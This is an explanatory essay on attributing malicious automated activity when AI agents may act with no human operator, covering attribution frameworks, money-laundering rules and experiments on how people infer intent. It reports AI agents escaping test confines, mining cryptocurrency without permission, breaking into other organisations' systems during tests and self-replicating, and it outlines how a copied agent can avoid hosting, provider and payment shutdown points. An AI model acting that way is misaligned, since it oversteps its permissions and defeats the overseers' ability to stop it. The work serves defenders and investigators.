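# The presumption of a human operator behind malicious automated activity

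## What it means for an attack to have someone behind it

Investigators of cyberattacks and online fraud normally presume that someone is behind the activity, meaning a person who picked the targets, runs the server that controls the malicious software and expects to profit. Arrests, sanctions and diplomatic protests all require such a person. AI agents, which are language models with access to tools, make the presumption less reliable. They can work for hours without anyone approving each step, and in laboratory tests some have copied themselves from machine to machine. If a population of such agents ever spread with nobody in charge, investigators who found it might well suspect a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

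Suppose a cloud provider discovers that forty stolen customer accounts are running the same software. The software searches for exposed passwords, uses them to get into more accounts and installs itself there. It also mines cryptocurrency, which collects in a wallet that nobody has ever withdrawn from. Investigators watch the traffic for three weeks and find no server sending the software orders and no sign of a person logging in. When one of them asks who is behind the attack, the team cannot even agree on what would count as an answer.

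The case is invented, but parts of it have real counterparts. In September 2026, a financially motivated actor used a framework of several AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). A month later, Fadilpašić's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (2026) described a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents into a cryptomining operation. Theft and mining of this sort are familiar crimes, and a criminal is the obvious suspect, but in the invented case every trace of the criminal is missing.

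### Agents, weights and command channels

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software, called the harness, executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The prompt is the text that gives the agent its task.

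The model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models can be as small as a few billion parameters, and no company controls where they run.

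This difference determines what an agent can copy. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a complete copy needs the weights, the harness and the prompt. Once all three are on a new machine, the copy depends on nothing outside it. Most users of the leading commercial models never have the weights. They rent access to the model, and their software sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. When Air and colleagues tested rented models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of an open model to install instead.

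An agent that rents its model can still copy itself, though not the model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, points out that such agents differ from one another only in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. The agent can copy those files to another server, install the same free harness there and go on renting the same model. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, about twenty million times as much. But the agent's copy depends on companies that can stop it. The company that hosts the server can switch it off, the model provider can refuse to serve it, and a payment service can cut off its money, although the essay adds that an agent may be able to change to another model or another currency. If the weights themselves sit on a stolen machine, the model provider can't stop the agent by refusing service. *AI models may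 be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) makes the same argument about malicious software that carries model weights with it, which can't be shut off from any central point.

Command and control, or C2, is the channel through which compromised machines receive instructions and return results. In a conventional network of hijacked computers, it often runs through a server that somebody rents and logs in to, which is why investigators go after it. An agent that carries its own model weights can do without the channel, because its instructions came in the prompt and the model on the machine works out the next step. An agent that uses a rented model does produce regular outside traffic, but that traffic goes to a company that sells the same service to millions of customers and may not know what this agent is doing.

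Attribution means deciding who is responsible for an attack. It can stop at a technical finding, such as that two intrusions used the same tools, or go as far as naming a person, group or state. The further it goes, the more it depends on what the investigator means by "responsible".

### Six roles in one question

"Who is behind it?" can refer to people in several roles. The author wrote the software, and the launcher started it. The operator is the person or group that directs the system while it acts, or could direct or stop it. The beneficiary gains from the activity. The question can also refer to the owner of the machines that run the software or the developer of the model inside it. A lone fraudster with a home-made program on a home computer fills every role except perhaps model developer, so the question seems to have one answer.

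*Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example in which the roles are split among several parties. Alice sets up an agent with OpenClaw, an open-source harness, names it BobClaw and tells it to make a copy of itself at the hosting company DigitalOcean. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a server, copies its files over and starts the second instance. The software's authors are the volunteers who wrote OpenClaw and whoever wrote BobClaw's text files. The machine belongs to DigitalOcean, and the model belongs to the company that trained it. Alice is the launcher and also the operator, even while asleep, because she can close the account in the morning. It is hard to name a beneficiary, because a second BobClaw is of little use to anyone.

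Suppose Alice dies that night. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents that turn feral after the death of their principals, the people they acted for. Alice is still the launcher, but the agent no longer has an operator unless an heir finds the password. DigitalOcean will presumably shut the server down if the bills go unpaid, but the agent might pay them itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines the prospect of AI systems that earn enough to sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. If BobClaw's copy covered its own hosting costs and spent the rest of its income on more servers, no person would ever receive any of the money it made.

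Scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its testing confines and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. This comes close to profit-making with no person behind it seeking the profit. The agent had developers, and somebody had started the test, but nobody had set up the mining to make money. An investigator who saw only the mining could have wrongly inferred that someone had.

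The team with the forty stolen accounts can fill at most two of the six roles. The cloud provider owns the machines, and the model, if the team can identify it, has a developer. The team cannot name a launcher, operator or beneficiary. Each of these people may be well hidden or may not exist, and three weeks of watching traffic will not be enough to determine which.

### Four explanations

What the team needs to know most urgently is who could stop the software, and that depends on which of four explanations is true.

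| Explanation | What is happening | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A person steers the activity while it runs. | The operator can, and so can police who reach the operator or the control channel. |
| Launched and left | A person started the activity on purpose and no longer steers it. | The launcher can, but only with a stop mechanism that still works. |
| Unknowing owner | An organisation's own agents cause the activity without its intending or noticing it. | The organisation can, once it learns that the agents are its own. |
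| Ownerless population | Self-copying agents run on resources that no accountable person controls. | Nobody can stop the whole; defenders have to find and remove each copy. |

All four possibilities fit the stolen accounts. A thief may be sending instructions through a channel that the team has missed. Or the thief may have written one long prompt in the spring, started the software, and since lost interest or been jailed for an unrelated crime. The agents might belong to a company that is testing them and believes they are confined to its own network. Or they might have outlasted the project they came from and now run entirely on stolen resources.

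Several cases of the unknowing owner occurred in 2026, though it may look like the least plausible of these. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's own security test. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) recounts this episode and similar admissions from two other laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, had found that agents it was testing had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in July after scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, among transcripts the scan had missed. Only Anthropic held the full record of that intrusion, and it did not know for about seven months that the intrusion had happened.

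A case can move from "launched and left" to "ownerless." Zhou and Freeman define a worm as software that spreads by copying itself to other machines, with no person needed at any step. Someone who releases an AI worm and keeps a working kill switch has launched it and left it. If the switch fails and the copies keep spreading over hijacked machines, the population has become ownerless, even though a particular person started it on purpose. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, uses the single term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" both for agents that someone deployed to persist and for agents that escaped from an ordinary service. This is sensible for defenders, since both kinds pose the same problem, but a prosecutor would want to distinguish them.

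An ownerless agent can still have a traceable origin. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as a population of agents that outlives its task and keeps running "without any principal's authorisation". Its actions are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed it, but nobody oversees them any more. Investigators may therefore trace such agents back to a model, a developer and a deployment, only to find that the organisation cannot recall them. Tracing the machines they run on has a similar limit. The rightful holder of a stolen account can close it, but this removes only one copy. Air and colleagues note that an agent that spreads by itself offers no single point of containment.

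### A weak and a strong presumption

The presumption of a human operator has a weak form and a strong form, and people switch between them without noticing. The weak form is that some person caused the activity, whether by writing the software, training the model, starting the agent or leaving a system unsecured. The strong form is that some person is now directing the activity and gains from it.

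The weak form is true under all four explanations, since even an ownerless population of agents began with a model that people trained and a deployment that people started. The strong form holds only if the activity is directed. It requires both direction and gain, and either can be absent without the other. A worm that its author can no longer steer may keep sending coins to the author's wallet. An unknowing owner could still switch the agents off but gains nothing from the break-in and usually stands to lose a lot.

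An investigator who argues that software does not write itself, and that somebody must therefore be running it, has slipped from the weak form to the strong one. The opposite slip appears in the headline of Richard Werner's August 2026 TechRadar article, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, about an intrusion into a major AI infrastructure platform that an autonomous system had carried out from start to finish. Although no human took the individual steps, someone may have launched the system or been able to halt it, and any such person could still be caught.

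*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, distinguishes malicious use from loss of control. In malicious use, the threat actor is a human who deliberately directs an AI system to cause harm, while in loss of control, the system acts outside human direction. The distinction works well at the extremes but is less helpful for software that a criminal launched and then lost control of. Such a case starts as malicious use and becomes loss of control without any change that a victim could see.

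### Whether an ownerless population exists

No ownerless population appears to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet validate their detection methods against real incidents, "because none have been confirmed". They must have meant serious cases, since they treat loss of control as a matter of degree and cite 698 credible incidents of scheming by AI systems that a British think tank had collected from public transcripts. Later disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute did not add a confirmed ownerless population. On 9 October, Sourbut (2026) judged in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own confinement, but that full escape remained "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Three days later, Zhou and Freeman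 published their experiments with small models. Saxton (2026) quotes their verdict in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only to the extent that a real case would be likely to come to light. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists detection as the first difficulty in shutting an agent down, because an agent that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Anthropic overlooked an intrusion by its own model while searching for that kind of event. Investigators who hold the strong presumption will also tend to record a missing operator as not yet found, so the count of confirmed cases could stay at zero for some time after the first real one. Still, the October assessments rest on what the systems could do as well as on what anyone had seen them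 do, and on that basis the true number is probably close to zero. The team with the forty accounts should expect to find a thief, but it should also keep a record of the evidence it would have seen by now if there were one.

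## How attribution methods and fraud rules build in a person

An investigator who took over the case of the forty stolen accounts would work from published frameworks and legal rules, as security firms, police and banks do. Nearly all of these have a place for a culprit. Some define an attack in a way that requires one. In others the place can be left blank, but the work then counts as unfinished.

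### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) formalizes what intrusion analysts already did by intuition. Its basic unit is the event, a single step in an intrusion. Every event has four features, drawn as the corners of a diamond. An adversary uses a capability, such as a piece of malware, over infrastructure, such as a rented server, against a victim.

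The lines between the corners show how an analyst can get from one to another. In the paper's example, a company finds malware on its network, and the malware contains the name of its command server. The name leads to an internet address, and firewall logs show which other machines have contacted that address. The address's registration details point to the adversary. More than a decade later, Trend Micro, a large security company, based its published *Threat Attribution Framework* on an adapted version of the model.

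The team investigating the forty accounts can fill in three of the Diamond Model's four corners in an afternoon. The capability is the software, the infrastructure is the accounts the software has already taken over, and the victims are the customers and the cloud provider. Investigators usually identify the adversary, the fourth corner, through a command server, but the team has not found one.

Caltagirone and colleagues assume that every intrusion has an adversary behind it. Their first axiom begins "For every intrusion event there exists an adversary" and says that this adversary is taking a step towards an intended goal. The second lists the kinds of adversary: insiders, outsiders, individuals, groups and organisations, all of whom break into computers to satisfy their needs. The sixth holds that adversary and victim always have some relationship, "even if distant, fleeting, or indirect".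 The model grew out of years of experience with intrusions, and the axioms fit most of that experience well. But because the method assumes the axioms, no case that an analyst works through with it can count as evidence against them.

The model also divides the adversary into the adversary operator, the hacker who carries out the intrusion, and the adversary customer, who stands to benefit from it. They may be the same person. This is close to the distinction between operator and beneficiary, but the model has no separate category for someone who starts an agent and leaves it unattended, who could still stop it but is not carrying anything out.

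The military definition of command and control is "the exercise of authority and direction over assets by a commander". This fits a conventional botnet, but not the traffic between an agent and the company that rents it a model, because the company isn't commanding anything. An analyst who classifies this traffic as command and control therefore assumes, by definition, that a commander is involved.

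An extended version of the Diamond Model adds a social and political link between adversary and victim. Caltagirone and colleagues compare the adversary to a consumer and the victim to a producer. The victim unwittingly supplies something, such as computing power or bank passwords, and the adversary uses it to meet a need, such as income, standing among hackers or an advantage over a rival state. An analyst can therefore work back from the victims to who would want them. Defenders can also respond by trying to change what the adversary wants. In a well-known early case, a phone call to the intruders' mothers stopped them after technical measures and public shaming had failed.

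The model treats self-spreading software as a tool and assumes there is always a person behind it. Caltagirone and colleagues describe a worm that happens to infect a valuable victim, after which the adversary notices the victim's value and takes a closer interest.

### From technique to culprit

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution into three levels. On the tactical level, forensic specialists establish how the intrusion worked. On the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what the operation consisted of and what sort of attacker ran it. On the strategic level, senior officials decide who was responsible and why they did it. Uncertainty grows with each level, because investigators can establish from log files how an intruder got in but can rarely determine a motive from them. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*,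 a guide for practitioners, uses the same levels and includes targeting intent and traces of identity in the evidence to weigh.

Rid and Buchanan object to the idea that a case is either solved or unsolved. They want analysts to develop competing hypotheses and managers to attack them, which leaves some room for surprises. Still, they describe attribution as "matching an offender to an offence", and much of the evidence they discuss consists of human habits. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' command infrastructure checked for instructions only during Shanghai office hours and stopped at lunchtime. In another 2014 case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, whose photo albums led the researcher to a military headquarters in Shanghai.

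An AI agent leaves no trace of lunch breaks or a personal photo album, but this would not necessarily make an analyst doubt that a person was involved, because Rid and Buchanan also offer rules for interpreting missing traces. Bureaucratic organisations with experienced staff generally make fewer mistakes than lone activists, and attackers who break into the same target again may belong to a large organisation with confused tasking. By these rules, an agent that made no typing errors and broke into the same machine twice would look like a big intelligence service. Bollinger and colleagues, by contrast, count doing far more than a task requires among the best signs of an AI agent.

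The rules were reasonable in 2014, when almost nothing except a person could run a complicated intrusion. They now also need to cover what each observation would mean if an AI agent had produced it.

In many cases, nobody asks who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan note that the damage usually determines how much effort goes into an investigation, and that a company or agency may ignore an intrusion that did no obvious harm. Agents that took only a little computing time might be removed as a technical nuisance, with no finding on whether a person was operating them.

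### Motive and benefit as sorting rules

Analysts separate crime from espionage largely by what the intruder took. According to Rid and Buchanan, credit card numbers and other goods that are easy to turn into money point to organised criminals. Product designs may point to companies in countries that engage in economic espionage, and documents on political or military strategy can point to intelligence agencies. Sometimes the malware contains a more direct clue. The code in Ouroboros, an operation that came to light in 2014, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

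These rules depend on who could use the stolen goods, so they are less reliable when software could use them too. Passwords, computing time and cryptocurrency are easy to sell, so investigators treat them as signs of crime and would refer the forty accounts directly to the fraud squad. But a self-copying agent would also need these resources to keep running.

Who benefits from an intrusion is weak evidence of who directed it, even when everyone involved is human. The theft of a carmaker's designs may help its competitors whether or not one of them ordered it. Rid and Buchanan treat a motive as a hypothesis that analysts must test. They also warn that intended and actual damage can differ, for example when an intruder who is only looking around knocks out a system by accident. Even in that example, the intruder had a reason for being there.

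The law turns some of these working assumptions into requirements. In a law review article on attribution, Eichensehr (2020) cites the American economic espionage statute, which covers the theft of a trade secret by someone "intending or knowing" that it will benefit a foreign government. A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the defendant intended or knew, as well as who would benefit. Eichensehr also notes that judges in data breach lawsuits have assumed that the hackers were criminals intent on fraud. This assumption helps the plaintiffs, who have to show a risk of harm before they can sue, because a thief who plans to use their data is a more obvious risk than an unused copy of it on a server.

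Sanctions also push companies to have attackers identified, because a company that pays a ransom may break the law if the money goes to a sanctioned group. If an analyst finds no one, the company's lawyers still cannot rule out a violation, since an unidentified group might be under sanctions.

### Following the money to a person

Rules against money laundering require a human being more strictly than any attribution method does. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, defines a beneficial owner as the natural person (a human, as opposed to a company) who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place.

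A bank that takes on a company as a customer identifies its beneficial owner in steps. It looks first for the people who hold a controlling share of the company. If there are none, or if the bank doubts that they are really in charge, it looks for people who exercise control in some other way. If it finds no one, it names whoever holds the position of senior managing official. The procedure exists because criminals hide behind chains of shell companies, and it is a good answer to that problem, since banks allowed to record "no owner" would do so for many customers. But if a software agent controlled a company's money, the bank's file would still contain a person's name, possibly that of a director who had signed some forms and never looked at the accounts.

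Suspicious activity reports, which banks send to the authorities when they suspect a crime, are more flexible. The American form has a section for the subject of the report and a box to tick when information about the subject is unavailable, so a bank can report a theft without naming a suspect. Long-standing rules require American banks to report suspected crimes involving $5,000 or more if they can identify a suspect, but only those involving $25,000 or more if they can't. For suspected money laundering, the threshold is $5,000 either way. Software that stole small sums from many banks and left no suspect could stay under the $25,000 threshold at each of them.

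The search for the controller is clearest in cases of money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their bank accounts. Some are paid for it, and others believe they have found a job or a partner. The name on the account is real, but investigators know that its holder usually takes orders from someone else. They look for details the accounts share, such as a device, phone number or internet address, and infer that one person or gang runs them all.

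Investigators can soundly infer from shared traces that accounts are under common control. The further assumption that the controller is human comes from experience with human gangs. An automated agent that opened accounts in stolen names, or hired people online to open them, would also leave a shared device and bewildered account holders.

### Unknown and none

Investigators can work without identifying a culprit. Caltagirone and colleagues expect the adversary corner to be empty for most events, at least at the time of discovery, and their method for grouping related events does not require it to be filled. In their worked example, an analyst uses internet addresses, a digital fingerprint of the malware and a recurring series of steps to sort 17 events and sequences of events into three groups, with three left over.

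Security firms routinely track activity before they name an actor. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-intelligence team, starts with clusters of activity, promotes some to temporary groups and names an actor only at the third level. Mandiant tracked a North Korean group from 2018 but did not announce it as APT43 until 2023. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* describes a scale on which, at one end, an analyst can link two intrusions from technical evidence alone and stop there. *Draw me like one of your French APTs*, a 2019 conference paper on how the industry describes attackers, criticizes a "counterproductive obsession with attribution" and accepts that some cases remain a mystery.

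Analysts sometimes work for years without knowing who the operator is, but the Diamond Model gives them no way to record that there is no operator. The model formally defines an event as a list of pairs, one of which is ⟨Adversary, Confidence⟩. An analyst who suspects a particular gang enters its name with a low confidence, while one who has no suspect leaves the pair blank. Caltagirone and colleagues treat a blank as a gap in knowledge that should prompt more searching. Under the model's first axiom, every event has an adversary, so a blank means that the analyst doesn't know who it is, and entering "none" would contradict the axiom.

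In practice, the model has no point at which repeated failure to find an operator counts as a result. A team that has found no trace of a thief has the same file after three years as after three weeks. Unit 42's ladder has a similar bias, since a group can only move up it towards a named actor. The labels of its two example groups, TGR-CR-0147 and TGR-CR-0185, include "CR", presumably short for "crime", so Unit 42 can assign a group a motive before naming it.

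MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has entries for groups, campaigns and software. Its *System Network Configuration Discovery* page describes an AI-run campaign with the words "the adversary configured Claude Code", which is accurate because people directed that campaign. An ownerless agent would fit poorly in the catalogue. Listing it as a group would suggest that it had members. It could be listed as software, but readers could not tell from the entry whether anyone was using it.

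Caltagirone and colleagues recommend a way of reasoning that is more open than their axioms, so the obstacle is smaller than it may seem. They urge analysts to write down competing hypotheses separately from the facts and, other things being equal, to prefer the simplest, meaning the one that adds the fewest unobserved events. For the forty accounts, the hypothesis of an active thief adds a hidden channel and some reason to leave the money alone. The hypothesis of an ownerless population adds an agent that can keep itself going and an origin that nobody has reported. Counting these additions doesn't decide between the two hypotheses, but it lets analysts compare them. The model was also designed for others to extend, so a team could add a field for whether an operator exists.

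Rid and Buchanan's attribution process allows the hypothesis that nobody is directing an operation, though they never list it. They also describe how operations respond to exposure, which could help to test that hypothesis. Someone dismantled Careto, a Spanish-language spying operation, within an hour of the security firm Kaspersky's report on it. Two other operations disappeared after Kaspersky described them, even though it hadn't named a suspected country. A quick retreat suggests that a person was following the coverage. The absence of a retreat is weaker evidence that nobody is in charge, since Rid and Buchanan also mention intruders who moved their servers and carried on.

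### An AI system in the adversary's corner

Bollinger and colleagues got around the first axiom differently, by keeping the role of adversary but assigning it to an AI agent. They believe they were the first to do this formally. They filled in the diamond twice, once for an agent that escapes its developer and once for an agent that an institution has deployed but no longer really controls.

| | Escaped agent | Agent inside an institution |
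|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A highly capable agent, possibly with copies | A system that the institution itself deployed |
| Intent | To preserve itself and gather resources in pursuit of some other goal | To do well on its assigned measures, such as cost or speed |
| Infrastructure | The developer's computers, then cloud servers or rented access to a model | The institution's own systems |
| Victim | The developer first, then cloud providers and the public | The institution, then everyone who depends on its decisions |
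| Attribution | Possible while investigators can still trace the agent to its origin | Easy, because everyone knows which system it is |

Attribution of the escaped agent relies on what Bollinger and colleagues call its lineage, meaning the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the deployment that allowed it to act. Lineage partly replaces the associates and communications that investigators would look for around a human suspect. It becomes less useful as the agent moves to its own infrastructure.

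They also describe where the diamond model fits poorly. An escaped agent has no network of people to map, its intent depends on training that outsiders may be unable to inspect, and it could gather in hours the resources that a human campaign would take weeks or months to acquire. The model fits the second case even less well. There is no intrusion, because the institution invited the system in, and there may be no distinct incident to investigate. The institution is both operator and victim. To detect the problem, someone has to judge whether the system still serves the institution's interests, which can't be determined from log files.

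In conventional attribution, investigators ask "who?", but the study concludes that they have to ask "what?" when an AI system may be out of control. It gives four possible answers: the system is pursuing the wrong goals, a human attacker has compromised it, it is working normally in unusual conditions, or someone is staging AI behaviour for commercial reasons.

One of the practitioners interviewed thought the comparison with human attackers was "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts who discover a new Russian group can draw on decades of writing about what Russia wants, but they have nothing similar for a rogue agent. Another interviewee still found the infrastructure and capability corners useful, as long as analysts stated which assumptions they had carried over. The second view seems better for the forty accounts, because nearly everything the team knows about them belongs to those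 two corners.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles are extrapolations. A more important limit for an investigator is that the study leaves out malicious use by humans, so the analyst in each scenario already knows that the adversary is an AI system. The scenarios show that the Diamond Model can represent a non-human adversary, but they do not help a team that has to choose between a human thief and an AI agent, or allow for both. Bollinger and colleagues write that existing frameworks have no established methods for answering "what?", and without one the team has little basis for entering anything but "unknown" in the adversary corner.

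## Experiments on how people infer intent and direction

Investigators may have learned to presume a human operator because for decades nearly every intrusion they solved led back to a person. Or people may be inclined to see intention behind events regardless of their experience. Investigators should give up a learned rule once enough cases contradict it, but such a bias would also distort how they read those cases.

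The closest experiments tested students, online volunteers and intelligence analysts. None tested security investigators on ownerless agents. A direct test would be easy to design. Two groups of investigators would get the same logs, and only one group's form would offer "no operator" as an answer. Without such a test, related research can show roughly how strong people's general tendency to see intent is, and whether the usual remedy works.

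### Reading intent into ambiguous acts

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, introduced the idea of an intentionality bias, proposing that people first assume every action is deliberate and correct themselves only if they can think of another explanation. In her first study, participants read sentences about actions that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire", and judged whether each was done on purpose or by accident. One group had 2.4 seconds per sentence and the other 5, according to *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019), a doctoral thesis that re-examined the work. For acts that are usually accidents, such as breaking a vase, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22% of the time and the other group 15%.

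In the second study, Rosset asked people to describe what came to mind when they read the sentences, and did not mention accidents. They tended to imagine deliberate acts, even for the sentence about the vase. In the third, people who had sorted 12 sentences by whether the act was intentional remembered more of the unintentional acts than people who had sorted the same sentences by pleasantness. Rosset took this as a sign that recognising an accident requires extra thought.

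Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, repeated the time-pressure study and found no such effect. Their participants responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts, the reverse of what Rosset's theory predicts. Eisenkoeck objects that their sample was smaller and their analysis different, and notes that the hurried group saw more intent when the two kinds of ambiguous sentence were combined. In her own online replication with 294 people, the hurried group called 32% of the usually accidental acts deliberate, compared with 27% in the other group.

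Carelessness could produce the same result, because hurried people who sometimes answer at random will say "on purpose" more often about acts that are mostly accidents. Eisenkoeck's hurried participants got more of the obvious sentences wrong, in both directions. But when she excluded everyone who did badly on those sentences, the gap among the remaining 207 people was still 28% to 23%. Time pressure therefore probably has a real effect of about five percentage points. Even so, hurried people called most of these acts accidents, and the team with the forty accounts has had three weeks, so it is not under the same time pressure.

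Other researchers replaced the sentences with videos, in case the wording was responsible. Moore and Pope (2014) showed people a hand with one finger strapped to a key. They told viewers that either the person was pressing the key or a hidden mechanism was pulling the finger down. The mechanism pulled it every time, but viewers judged 64% of the movements intentional. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, used the same task while some participants held digits in memory. Among 323 people online, those with nothing to remember judged 59% of the movements intentional and those with six digits judged 63% intentional, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A smaller laboratory experiment found no effect either. Under Rosset's model, people see intent automatically and have to reason their way out of it, so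 the distracted group should have seen clearly more of it. The three researchers concluded that the model is incomplete.

Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025), in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, go further and reject the automatic bias. In their preregistered study, 41 people watched similar videos and saw more intention when the finger was bent, as if to press a button, than when it was straight. They argue that people weigh cues such as posture and speed, which is consistent with having learned from experience what deliberate movement looks like.

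The way an act is described also affects whether people see it as intentional. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) reports, across five studies, that people judged concrete, low-level behaviour to be intentional regardless of what they knew about the person's state of mind. That information did change their judgement when the behaviour was described more abstractly. An intrusion log consists almost entirely of concrete acts, such as a login, a copied file or a changed password. If the finding carries over, people will see each entry as deliberate well before they know what the intrusion was for.

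Each line may well be deliberate in a sense, since the software on the forty accounts searches for passwords to meet a goal it was given or formed along the way. The inference from "this was no accident" to "a person is directing it" is doubtful, and none of the studies of vases and fingers tested it, because they all began with a person whose intentions were in question.

### Plans seen in coincidence

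Two books about foreign policy and intelligence deal with situations closer to that of the investigators. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that governments tend to see one another's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is. What looks like a strategy may be an accident or the uncoordinated work of two departments. Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, listed this perception of central direction among the biases that analysts should watch for in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He also described how Londoners in the Second World War developed theories about where German bombs would fall and used them to decide where to live. A later analysis found that the hits were scattered almost at random.

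Jervis and Heuer support this point with historical cases, not experiments. Such cases show that the error happens but not how often, because nobody collects the times when analysts suspected a plan and were right. The London example is also limited evidence against the presumption of a human operator, because Germany really was bombing the city and Londoners were wrong only about how carefully it aimed. Someone who makes this kind of mistake overrates how organised an operator is, for instance by taking a clumsy second break-in for part of a campaign. Seeing an operator where none exists is a bigger mistake, and neither book's argument depends on people making it.

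There is some experimental evidence that people who see intent more readily are also more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) gave students 12 of Rosset's most ambiguous sentences with no time limit. The 86 students whose answers they analysed imagined a deliberate act for 7.5 of the 12 on average, and those who did so more often also agreed slightly more with general conspiracy theories. The correlation was 0.22, so each tendency accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

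### Guessing who is on the other end

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people and gave each judge five minutes with one partner.

| Hidden partner | Share of judges who said "human" |
|---|---|
| A real person | 67% |
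| GPT-4 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 22% |

This experiment comes closest to testing what people assume when they can't see the other party. The judges took a third of the real people for machines. If they had presumed each partner was human until something suggested otherwise, they should have judged nearly all the real people human. Averaged over the four kinds of partner, about 48% of verdicts were "human", so the judges showed no sign of a strong default in either direction.

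These judges knew that they might be talking to a machine. Jones and Bergen expect people to be easier to fool in ordinary life, where they are not on the lookout, and an investigator opening a fraud file usually isn't either. They think the real people scored low because, as people come to expect more of AI, they mistake more humans for it. An assumption that shifts in this way is more like a learned rule than a fixed bias. Judges who rated themselves knowledgeable about language models were no more accurate than the others.

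Jones and Bergen's better-known 2025 results come from a different design, in which the judge talks to a person and a model at the same time and has to pick the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* (2026) describes the work as the first to find models passing as human as often as people do in Turing's original format. The 73% figure is evidence of how well a model can imitate a person, but it reveals little about whether people assume a human by default, because the judges knew that exactly one of their two partners was human.

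*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a similar result from the same design in Finland, although the researchers had expected the language to reveal which participant was ChatGPT 5.2. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 could not decide. In about a third of the rounds, the judges relied mainly on language, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. These judgements were wrong more often than right. The judges did better when they looked for known limitations of language models.

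In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was prompted to use slang and make occasional spelling mistakes, and judges cited informal tone and misspellings among their reasons for a "human" verdict. Attribution analysts also look for small human traces, and an agent can now leave some of them without a person operating it. The comparison is limited because the team with the forty accounts is reading commands and network traffic and cannot question anyone.

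### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the standard remedy for jumping to conclusions in intelligence work. Analysts list all the explanations they can think of, then the evidence, and mark in a grid whether each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help them choose between them. The analysts then try to eliminate hypotheses, and prefer the one with the least evidence against it to the one with the most in its favour.

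Agencies adopted ACH widely before anyone had tested it much. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared how well analysts who had just learned the method and untrained colleagues from the same cohort judged probabilities. The trained group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the 50 analysts in the same experiment reached their answers. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and the evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, was mixed. In a separate experiment, Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. The research is limited,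 but it gives little reason to rely on the method.

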